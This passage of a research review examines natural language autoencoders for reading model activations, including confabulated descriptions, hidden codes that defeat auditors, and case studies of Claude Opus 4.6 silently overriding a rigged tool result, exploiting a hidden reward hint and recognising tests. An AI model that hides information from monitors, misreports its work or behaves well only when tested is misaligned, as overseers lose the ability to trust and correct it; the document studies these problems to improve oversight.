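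Nothing in this procedure requires readable English either. In early runs without a warm start, some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving, which gave the researchers another reason to use one. During reinforcement learning they also apply a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In simplified form, the verbalizer's training maximizes

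−‖h − ĥ‖² − β · KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer after the warm start),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it learned from Claude's analyses. Šekrst and Geld point out that the fluency of the descriptions comes from this penalty and the warm start, not from the reconstruction objective.

The usual score for a finished NLA is the fraction of variance explained:

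FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3–0.4, and the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on Claude models reached 0.6–0.8. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain costs more than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

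### Anthropic's own checks

A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, in which words carry information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but those rewrites also remove information. The reconstructor apparently relies more on what the descriptions mean than on their exact wording.

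They also measured how often the descriptions were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions from the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and checked each one against the source text. The text supported 64% of claims about its themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the NLA named a historical source that a passage about Korean historical records did not mention.

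When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were true more often than claims that appeared at only one. They therefore looked for themes and repeated claims in the descriptions rather than single details. Repetition offers little protection against a consistent bias, as with agreement among an oracle's samples.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the reconstructor could be used to check single claims. Deleting a true claim from a description increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both differences held on average but were noisy for individual texts, so the reconstructor provides only a weak check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training,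 although one would expect it to fall if true claims help more.

These results cover only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model is thinking.

### Identifying and describing

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property. Suppose an NLA describes an activation as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half of the description identifies the activation by distinguishing it from others, while the second characterizes it by saying what it does. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second does not change the score. Replacing the second half with the false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt vector. Intervening on the activation could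 distinguish these versions, because they predict different behavior when it changes.

They interpret Anthropic's deletion test the same way. False claims on a related topic helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. A score that measured truth would treat all false claims alike, so this result is consistent with a score that measures how close a claim is to the text. True claims may do best only because they tend to be the closest.

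One objection is that the words used to characterize a state can affect the reconstruction and even the target model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say that even numbers were "penalized" rather than "rewarded", steered Claude with the difference between the two reconstructions, and changed its answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows only that the new word leads to a different region of activation space, and that this region influences the answer. The same steering could work whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

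The argument establishes that a good score doesn't require a true description, but not how often high-scoring descriptions are false. Denamganaï (2026) formalizes the argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*. An NLA's verbalizer could always write "dog" for "cat" and "cat" for "dog", while its reconstructor swapped the words back before doing anything else. Every reconstruction would be as good as it was without the swap, but the descriptions would mislead readers. Denamganaï proves that the same holds for any consistent relabelling of the descriptions, so no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee what a reader will learn from them.

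### True information that earns nothing

Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an activation h that has only two numbers and is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The reconstructor must guess a vector u of length 1. The squared error is 2 − 2(h·u), which is 0 if the guess is right, 2 if it is perpendicular to h and 4 if it is opposite to h.

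Without any description, guessing (1, 0) gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, for an average of 2. Every other guess also averages 2. Now suppose we have a correct description of the activation as horizontal, which rules out half the possibilities. Guessing (1, 0) gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which still averages 2, and guessing (0, 1) gives 2 every time. The description is true and informative, but it doesn't change the best possible loss.

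In general,

best loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. The two horizontal activations average to (0, 0), as do all four together. A description that says "right or up" also rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two average to (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71, and the best loss falls to 0.59. Reinforcement learning would reward the second description and not the first, although they are equally informative.

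Real activations are unlikely to cancel this neatly, so the example proves that the blind spot exists but doesn't show how large it is. It also doesn't explain why NLAs produce false details. Training rewards a false word whenever it helps the reconstructor, which is more relevant to that question.

### A warm start on false statements

Denamganaï and Lek et al. both cite an experiment on the warm start that shows how far reconstruction and accuracy can diverge. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the usual warm start. For the other's warm start, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the NLAs' claims against 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit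 to claims that were partly right.

| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved the second NLA until it rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, but 99.3% of its claims were still inaccurate. Anyone comparing the two by FVE would have concluded they were about equally good.

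A few accurate words may have given the reconstructor much of the information it needed. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and an activation taken at the last token depends heavily on that token. Another NLA, warm-started on only the final paragraph of each of Claude's analyses, which discusses the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements also kept to the text's general subject, which the reconstructor could learn to use.

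Training removes some of what the verbalizer learns in the warm start. In another run, the researchers ended each of Claude's analyses with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add it to every description, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation and took up space in descriptions of limited length. A clause that contributes nothing to the reconstruction can therefore be a disadvantage, unlike in Šekrst and Geld's idealized example. Training removes such useless statements, but it doesn't penalize false ones that help the reconstruction.

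These NLAs used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's configuration for the same model. The result might be less extreme for a large model.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The audit used Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions of web texts. A second model replaced one claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the description alone. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from both versions, and Dingeto computed

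drop = r(original description) − r(description with one claim changed),

where r is a similarity score that is 0 for reconstructions matched with the wrong activations and 1 for perfect ones. If r falls from 0.84 to 0.78, the drop is 0.06. Dingeto counted a claim as one the reconstruction depended on if the drop exceeded 0.05.

Only 2.1% of the claims met this standard, although the average description scored 0.84. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. The test requires precise edits. An earlier editing model often rewrote the surrounding words as well, which inflated the results about sevenfold.

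The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where a topic was known to be present in the activation, the test detected it only 28% of the time. A claim can also be true without affecting the reconstruction, for example if another passage in the description conveys the same information. The other 98% of the claims therefore aren't necessarily false, but a high overall score gives almost no support to any individual claim.

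Other edits indicated that the reconstructor was using the gist of the whole description. Paraphrasing the description preserved 89% of the score, while masking its content words preserved only 4%. This may be because the activations contain few specifics. Linear probes recovered specific facts from them about a third as well as they recovered the gist. If the specifics are mostly absent, a verbalizer that writes them has to make them up. Whether they are absent is still unsettled, since a linear probe can miss information stored in another form, and Denamganaï maintains that the activations do carry details of the conversation.

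Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can also game the reconstruction score, so a high score is no evidence of honesty.

### Private codes

Anthropic found little sign of hidden codes in its paraphrase tests, but Dingeto found them in every standard run of a synthetic sandbox. The target models were small transformers trained to predict stories built from a template. Each story had a name, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the first three facts and before the last two. Because the template fixed these facts, Dingeto could tell whether a claim was true without using a judge.

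In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror and would go on to paint. This description scored 0.94. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, so the reconstruction depended on both false words. It also depended on "paint", although the target model had not yet read the part of the story that gives the activity. The verbalizer and the reconstructor were using these words as signals with meanings different from their ordinary ones.

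A paraphrase test could miss such a code, because a reconstructor that has learned to treat "market" as a sign of something else may treat "bazaar" the same way. A better test replaces the reconstructor with an independent one that has never seen this verbalizer's descriptions. When Dingeto did this, the share of code words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The reconstruction still depended on true claims, which it would not have done if the new reconstructor were merely weaker.

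Denamganaï tried a similar replacement on two released NLAs, using a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs to compare descriptions with true and false accounts of a conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better when the accounts appeared in their exact wording, which suggests that this NLA has some private conventions. Both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from false, so private conventions cannot be the main reason that released NLAs mislead readers.

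### Does more training make it worse?

Lek and colleagues measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash split each description into claims and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the source text. It marked 93% of claims as contradicted or unsupported for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B, and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA instead produced the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames resemble the real one, so they may well have helped the reconstructor.

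Lek and colleagues then repeated Anthropic's training recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed flat. In the experiment with the false warm start, the share of accurate claims from the NLA with the usual warm start also fell, from 21% to 7.6%.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

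- **Target model.** Anthropic's result comes from NLAs for Claude models, while the others used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.
- **Judge.** Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5, Lek and colleagues used DeepSeek, and the warm-start experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 with partial credit. Lek and colleagues also excluded claims about upcoming text and hidden computation.
- **Data.** The training texts differed, and Lek and colleagues had a Qwen model write the analyses for the warm start instead of Claude.

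A difference in judges could easily explain why one study reports more false claims than another. It explains the different trends less well, because each study used the same judge throughout training. The target model or the training data seems the more likely cause.

The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index of confabulation, but half of that index measures writing defects such as unfinished sentences and repetition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the writing gets worse during training. In the reruns, the share of unsupported claims and the share of text they occupied rose by at most about 11 percentage points from an already high level. Running one judge on saved versions of both the Claude and the open NLAs would help settle whether the trend differs. None of the three studies found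 that better reconstruction made the descriptions written by normally trained NLAs more accurate.

### What readers can still learn

Inaccurate descriptions can be informative. When another model read only the descriptions from the four released NLAs, it correctly answered 79–86% of questions about properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. A reader can still learn that a text is about Korean history from a description that contains an invented Korean historical source.

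Denamganaï's experiments show where this kind of information runs out. For each of about 95 real chatbot conversations per target model, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. Readers then ranked the accounts. To allow for accounts that looked true or false without any evidence, Denamganaï gave readers the wrong evidence as a baseline and defined

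gain = (score with the right evidence − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

If a reader scores 0.4 with the wrong description and 0.55 with the right one, the gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.6, or 25%. For Qwen2.5-7B, readers had gains of 58–74% when they only had to tell which conversation a description came from. When a language model had to tell the true account from close rivals, its gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the full transcript, its gain was 92–100%.

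A description of one activation can't contain everything in a conversation, so some of this loss is unavoidable. The pattern still fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction. NLA training compares a description with one activation at a time and never tests whether the description rules out a similar but false account.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to name a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions contained information that Qwen could represent but not readily report. An auditor with a stronger model might not need them, however, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from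 the text alone.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that a rising reconstruction score is a poor guide to when to stop training. Results on all their tests improved sharply over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. The NLAs had probably replaced details that matter to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

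### Changing the reward

An independent reconstructor can expose a private code, but it offers little protection against ordinary confabulation, because any reconstructor that understands English can infer "Korean history" from an invented Korean source. To address this, Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to recover the original activation. They reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make this recovery easier across many noise levels.

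In the example with four directions, suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to (0, 1) as to the true activation. At the noise level Lek and colleagues use in their illustration, the best estimate without a description is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1) and moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0). This reduces the squared error to about 0.01, so the description now earns a reward, which was not possible before.

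The next table compares the methods on two measures, unsupported claims and accuracy on the questions about the source text.

| Target model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Accuracy on questions about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released NLA | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| | Rerun of the same recipe | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released NLA | 83.1% | 84.7% |
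| | Rerun of the same recipe | 77.8% | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Rerun of the same recipe | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% |

Compared with the reruns, Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 9 to 17 points with little change in accuracy, but most of its claims were still unsupported. It mainly prevented the increase in confabulation during reinforcement learning, leaving confabulation near or below its level after the warm start. On a third measure, predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did slightly worse than the reruns for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma. The new reward still depends only on predicting the activation, so it can favor a false word that improves the prediction.

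Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly. After 500 steps of ordinary training, they added 50 steps in which a language model checked the descriptions against the text, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. This substantially increased the share of accurate claims. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague statement is hard to prove wrong.

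This remedy helps only with claims that the text can confirm or refute, and it may discourage some of the most valuable claims. After the extra training, the NLAs were less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. An injected concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a judge who sees only the text could mistake a correct report of it for a confabulation. The judge could make the same mistake about a report of an unspoken suspicion or plan.

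### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy leaves the NLA alone and changes the target model. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers that read a chosen layer during training and predict facts selected in advance. The target model then minimizes

language-modelling loss + w · classifiers' loss,

where w sets how much the second part counts. This encourages the target model to keep the selected facts in a form that a linear probe can read. To make sure that the added classifiers and the model had not developed a code of their own, Dingeto measured readability with new probes trained afterwards.

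In the sandbox, explanations from new NLAs for the RECAP models were almost always correct about the selected facts, and no private codes appeared in five runs. Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with RECAP, using as the selected facts which of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. An NLA trained afterwards was right about 44% of the words it named, compared with 6% for an NLA on an ordinary version of the model. A probe did better than either NLA. It separated the NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. The probe could be used to catch many of the NLA's mistakes, but anyone with such a probe may not need the NLA's account of those facts.

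For 64 words, the language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats, which corresponds to about 1% less probability on the correct next token and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14–0.20 nats. The benefit also fades if developers continue training without the classifiers. After 250 such steps, the probes' AUROC for the selected words fell from about 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.85, and after 2,000 steps it was close to the ordinary model's. Applying the classifiers' loss on every tenth step preserved most of the benefit.

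RECAP has no effect on facts outside the selected set. For words the classifiers had not covered, probes on the RECAP model did no better than probes on the ordinary one. RECAP also does not show whether the model uses the information it stores, and when Dingeto patched the activations at the chosen layer, the model's behavior barely changed. For auditing, the larger obstacle is the need for correct labels during training. A developer can label which words have appeared in a text, but nobody has labels for whether a model privately suspects it is being tested or is pursuing a hidden goal.

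## When different methods agree

A reconstruction score gives little support to any single claim in an NLA's description, so researchers who use NLAs look for a second source of evidence. Anthropic says its researchers try to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. The methods need to be independent because two tools that make the same mistakes can agree and both be wrong.

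### How much a second report adds

Suppose auditors use a tool to check 1,000 claims about a model, of which 200 are true. If the tool reports 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, it will report 120 true claims and 160 false ones. A claim it reports therefore has a 120/280, or about 43%, probability of being true.

A second tool with the same error rates, but with errors independent of the first tool's, would report 60% of the 120 true claims and 20% of the 160 false ones. Both tools would then report 72 true claims and 32 false ones, so the probability that a reported claim is true would rise to 72/104, or about 69%. If the second tool instead shared all the first tool's errors, it would repeat all 280 reports and the probability would stay at 43%.

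Most pairs of tools are partly independent. If the added tool copies the original half the time and is independent the other half, it confirms 96 of the true claims and 96 of the false ones, so a claim it confirms has a 50% probability of being true.

Independent tools should still agree often. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) gives the example of two instruments that measure the same quantity. Their readings are usually close because both are close to the true value, but once that value is fixed, one instrument's error gives no information about the other's. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, warns that multiplying the strengths of several pieces of evidence, as in the 69% calculation, is valid only if the pieces are independent.

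### What tools can have in common

Interpretability tools can share errors for at least five reasons:

- **Training data.** Two NLAs that learn from the same guesses about a model's thoughts can inherit the same mistakes. An NLA in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that started from false statements still wrote almost nothing else after reinforcement learning.
- **The layer.** On six models with secret words, Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA named the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it had learned to read. Two tools that both read layer 24 could easily miss the same secret.
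- **The base model.** A decoder that starts as a copy of the target model has the target's knowledge and habits, and so does any other decoder that starts from the same copy.
- **The judge.** If one language model scores both tools' output, its misreadings affect both scores.
- **The researcher's hypothesis.** An NLA description contains many claims and an SAE shows many active features, so a researcher who expects a particular answer has a good chance of finding something that fits.

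Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem of shared judges and base models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As judges, models overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

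*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Although the paper doesn't study reading activations, its result is a reason not to treat judge models from different companies as independent.

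### Replies in Russian

The best-known attempts to corroborate an NLA come from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Early training snapshots of this model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports a decoder's descriptions of this message. The description mentioned Russian at the word "next", well before "vodka", and read "broken English, likely translated from Russian" at "sitting". An activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so the early mention of Russian cannot have come from "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

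An SAE feature that promotes words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" was also active at "next". The decoder began as a copy of an early Opus 4.6 snapshot, so it might have learned the same odd association between certain English phrases and Russian, and written "Russian" without finding it in the activation. An SAE is too simple to fill in an answer that way, so the active feature is useful corroboration.

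The system card calls this decoder an activation oracle, although the decoder wrote free-form descriptions and did not answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later presented the same case as a result from their NLA, apparently with the same analysis of five conversations. The decoder and the NLA are probably versions of one tool, so counting them as two methods would count the same evidence twice.

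The strongest evidence came from the training data. The foreign language appeared in the descriptions before any obvious cue, so the researchers suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. This evidence is strong because the training data shares no layer, base model or judge with an NLA, and because the search could have found nothing.

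The search confirmed that the faulty examples existed. It did not show that they caused the Russian replies, although Anthropic says in its announcement that they did. Retraining a snapshot without those examples would test this. The claim by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that the model had become fixated on the user's native language is also unproved. The model may have learned to answer certain kinds of English in Russian without representing anything about the user.

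### A rigged calculator

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to run code to get the answer. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the result was 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

SAE features related to bugs and deception were active, which led the researchers to ask whether the model intended to deceive. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. An "ends in 91" feature from that earlier calculation then outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The NLA's descriptions likewise indicated that the model had calculated 491 in advance and returned to it.

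The graph is good corroboration for the precomputed answer because it traces how information moved between tokens, while an NLA describes one activation at a time. But it is weaker evidence than the Dallas experiment because the published accounts don't describe suppressing the "ends in 91" feature in the original model to see whether the answer changed to 492.

The accounts also differ on which method came first. In the system card, the researchers get the explanation from the graph and use the decoder only for what happened after the answer. In the later paper, they get a possible explanation from the NLA and then validate it with the graph. If they already knew the graph's result when they read the NLA's descriptions, they knew which of its many claims to look for, and the agreement is less impressive.

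The evidence about deception is less clear. After the model wrote "491", the decoder described an assistant "attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer", and SAE features for deception and false information became active. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concludes that the model recognised afterwards that its report was misleading, but had not planned to mislead.

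All three findings could have a simpler cause. The conversation contained both 492 and 491, and a state that registers the mismatch could activate the features, prompt the decoder's sentence and lead an imagined user to ask for confirmation. The decoder's sentence is also wrong about the arithmetic, since 491 was correct and only the account of the tool's output was false. The evidence supports the claim that the model precomputed its answer and probably had some state that tracked the discrepancy, but not that it judged itself to be deceiving anyone.

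### Steering with an edited description

For the other two cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA itself to intervene on the model. They edited a description, had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited version into activations, and took the difference Δ between the two results. They then added this difference to the target model's activation h at one token:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

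where α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. With α = 0.5 and Δ = (0.1, 0), the formula adds (2.5, 0). It would add exactly the same amount if Δ were (0.001, 0), because only the direction of Δ matters. A successful result therefore does not show that the edited words made much difference to the reconstruction.

One experiment used a couplet whose first line describes a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and Opus 4.6 went on to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, but fewer than 80% of the couplets ended in either word. Some ended in odd phrases such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente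 and colleagues put the overall success rate at about half.

They also tried replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located rhyme planning. The Opus NLA may have been trained at the wrong layer.

These results show that a change at the line break can influence a word several tokens later. They are weaker evidence that the unedited activation contained a plan to write "rabbit". The edited text was full of the word "mouse", so the added direction may just have made "mouse" more likely everywhere. Any language model that can recover "carrot" and "grab it" from the activation could also easily infer "rabbit" from them. Lindsey and colleagues earlier found evidence of planning with a different method, but in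 a different model.

The remaining experiment avoids the repeated-word problem. It uses a setup from *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which describes tests of OpenAI models. The user asks for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt indicates that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without that line and almost always an even one with it, and it never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions stated that even numbers were rewarded and that the model was weighing both kinds of answer.

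Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the code, averaged the resulting differences over five descriptions, and added the average at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and did so more than when they added a random direction. Every answer was still a number, so the edit had not simply broken the model. Because the edit doesn't mention odd numbers, they take the result as evidence that the NLA captured a belief that precedes the choice of number.

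Small changes to the prompt, the size of the reward or numerical details of the computation affected how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. This limits what the experiment shows about Opus in general, but it does not weaken the comparison between steered and unsteered runs in the same setting.

Šekrst and Geld doubt that the steered state has to be a belief. On their weaker reading, the edit may work like an instruction, as if someone had added a line to the prompt saying that even numbers now lose points. The original tests make this plausible because changing a word in the prompt was enough to change the answer. The OpenAI models exploited the hint when the field had a name like "score" but not when it was called "cost" or "loss".

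The weaker reading also points to a gap in the method. The reconstructor can convert any text into an activation, including a made-up description. Steering therefore tests how the edited words affect the model, not whether the verbalizer read the original words from it. A control could close part of this gap by having a language model write a description from the prompt alone, then making the same edit and steering with the result. If the control worked equally well, the original steering experiment would provide no evidence that the verbalizer had read its description from the model.

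Šekrst and Geld want every check to rely on something the verbalizer could not have adapted to in training. The target model's answers meet this condition, but the reconstructor doesn't because it was trained alongside the verbalizer. An independent reconstructor would rule out a private code between the two, but the edit could still work like an instruction.

### What SAE features can confirm

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked NLA descriptions against SAE features on a larger scale. They report generally strong agreement, but say this is hard to measure because the descriptions are often more specific than the broad concepts features capture.

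This mismatch matters because a feature for Korean history supports the claim that a passage is about Korean history, but it would also be active if the NLA's description had the wrong king or a made-up source. Only 24% of the Opus NLA's claims about specific details were supported by the text. Suppose a matching broad feature is active for 95% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. Finding the feature active then raises the probability that a claim is true from 24% to 25%. The descriptions could therefore agree well with the SAE even though most of their details were wrong.

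A useful control would compare each description with the features from a different passage on the same subject. If the agreement were nearly as strong as with the original passage's features, it would reflect the subject and not the particular activation. Anthropic's SAE and NLA for Opus 4.6 both read activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, so they may also miss the same information.

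The features' labels are uncertain as well. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) notes that researchers usually check a label by steering at a single strength. In Qwen3-1.7B, the label "disclaimer" describes one feature well only over part of its range. Increasing the feature produced more disclaimers at first and then fewer, until the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher.

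### The checks that readers don't see

Tools often give different answers, or one gives no answer to compare. Bai, in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, compared a model's own answers, an activation oracle and an NLA on questions about stories the model was going to write. The NLA's descriptions contained no answer to more than 95% of the questions. Bai suggests that the methods may describe different parts of a computation, or different mechanisms behind the same behavior, or that some of their output may have little basis in the model. A disagreement therefore doesn't show which tool is wrong.

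Fraser-Taliente and colleagues selected their case studies to show readers what NLA descriptions look like, and they give corroborating evidence for each one. They disclose several failures in these cases, including the unsuccessful replacement in the rhyme experiment. But they don't say how many other hypotheses from NLA descriptions failed a check or were never checked. Lindsey and colleagues did publish a success rate for their graphs.

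The missing number affects how strongly a published agreement supports a claim. The 69% probability in the opening example assumes that researchers ran one further tool and would have published the result either way. Suppose they instead ran three independent tools and published the case if at least one agreed. They would then publish 94% of the true claims and 49% of the false ones, so a reader who knew only that some tool had agreed should put the probability at 59%. If the reader learned that exactly one of the three had agreed, the probability would fall to 36%, lower than it was before any of the three checks.

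Researchers could reduce this problem by writing down the claim they take from an NLA before they use another method, choosing that method in advance, and publishing every result. It would also help if the person reading the NLA's descriptions had not seen the attribution graph.

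## Claims about beliefs and hidden reasoning

These precautions help when a second method could refute the claim. For example, Anthropic's researchers could look for the cause of the Russian replies in the training data. But nobody has a record of whether a model privately believed a conversation was a test, or of how it reached an answer without writing out its reasoning. For such claims, researchers have to check whether a tool's readings match what they would expect if the claims were true.

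### Measuring what nobody can observe

Psychologists face the same problem when they measure a state such as anxiety. They ask whether a questionnaire has construct validity, meaning that its scores behave as the unobservable property should. Anxiety scores should rise before an exam, fall after effective treatment, and stay the same if the font changes. Scores from a questionnaire that asked only about a racing heart would also rise before an exam, but they would rise when people climbed stairs too. Researchers who checked the scores only before exams could easily mistake the questionnaire for a measure of anxiety.

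A convincing account from the subject cannot replace such tests. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments on "choice blindness", in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers sometimes secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. They worded these explanations much as people worded explanations for real choices. The researchers could tell the false explanations from the real ones only because they had recorded the original choice.

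### Counting signs of suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

The most thorough attempt to validate a decoder's claims about belief focuses on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers worry about evaluation awareness because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass every safety evaluation and still misbehave in use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by picking 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. The NLA described the activation at each token, and a grader decided whether the description referred to a test. If at least one description did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. A separate grader checked whether Opus itself had mentioned a test, which gave a rate of stated awareness for comparison.

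The researchers found it hard to write a grader that could distinguish descriptions of a test from descriptions of a task's format or subject. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the final grader on 97%. This shows that the grader applied their criterion well, but the criterion was generous. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the phrase "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness of being tested, although a model can recognise a typical benchmark question without believing that it is being tested. A mention of an Indian chemistry exam format did not count.

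Counting a transcript as aware on the strength of one description also makes the result sensitive to rare errors. If each description has a probability p of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, then

probability of wrongly flagging a transcript = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

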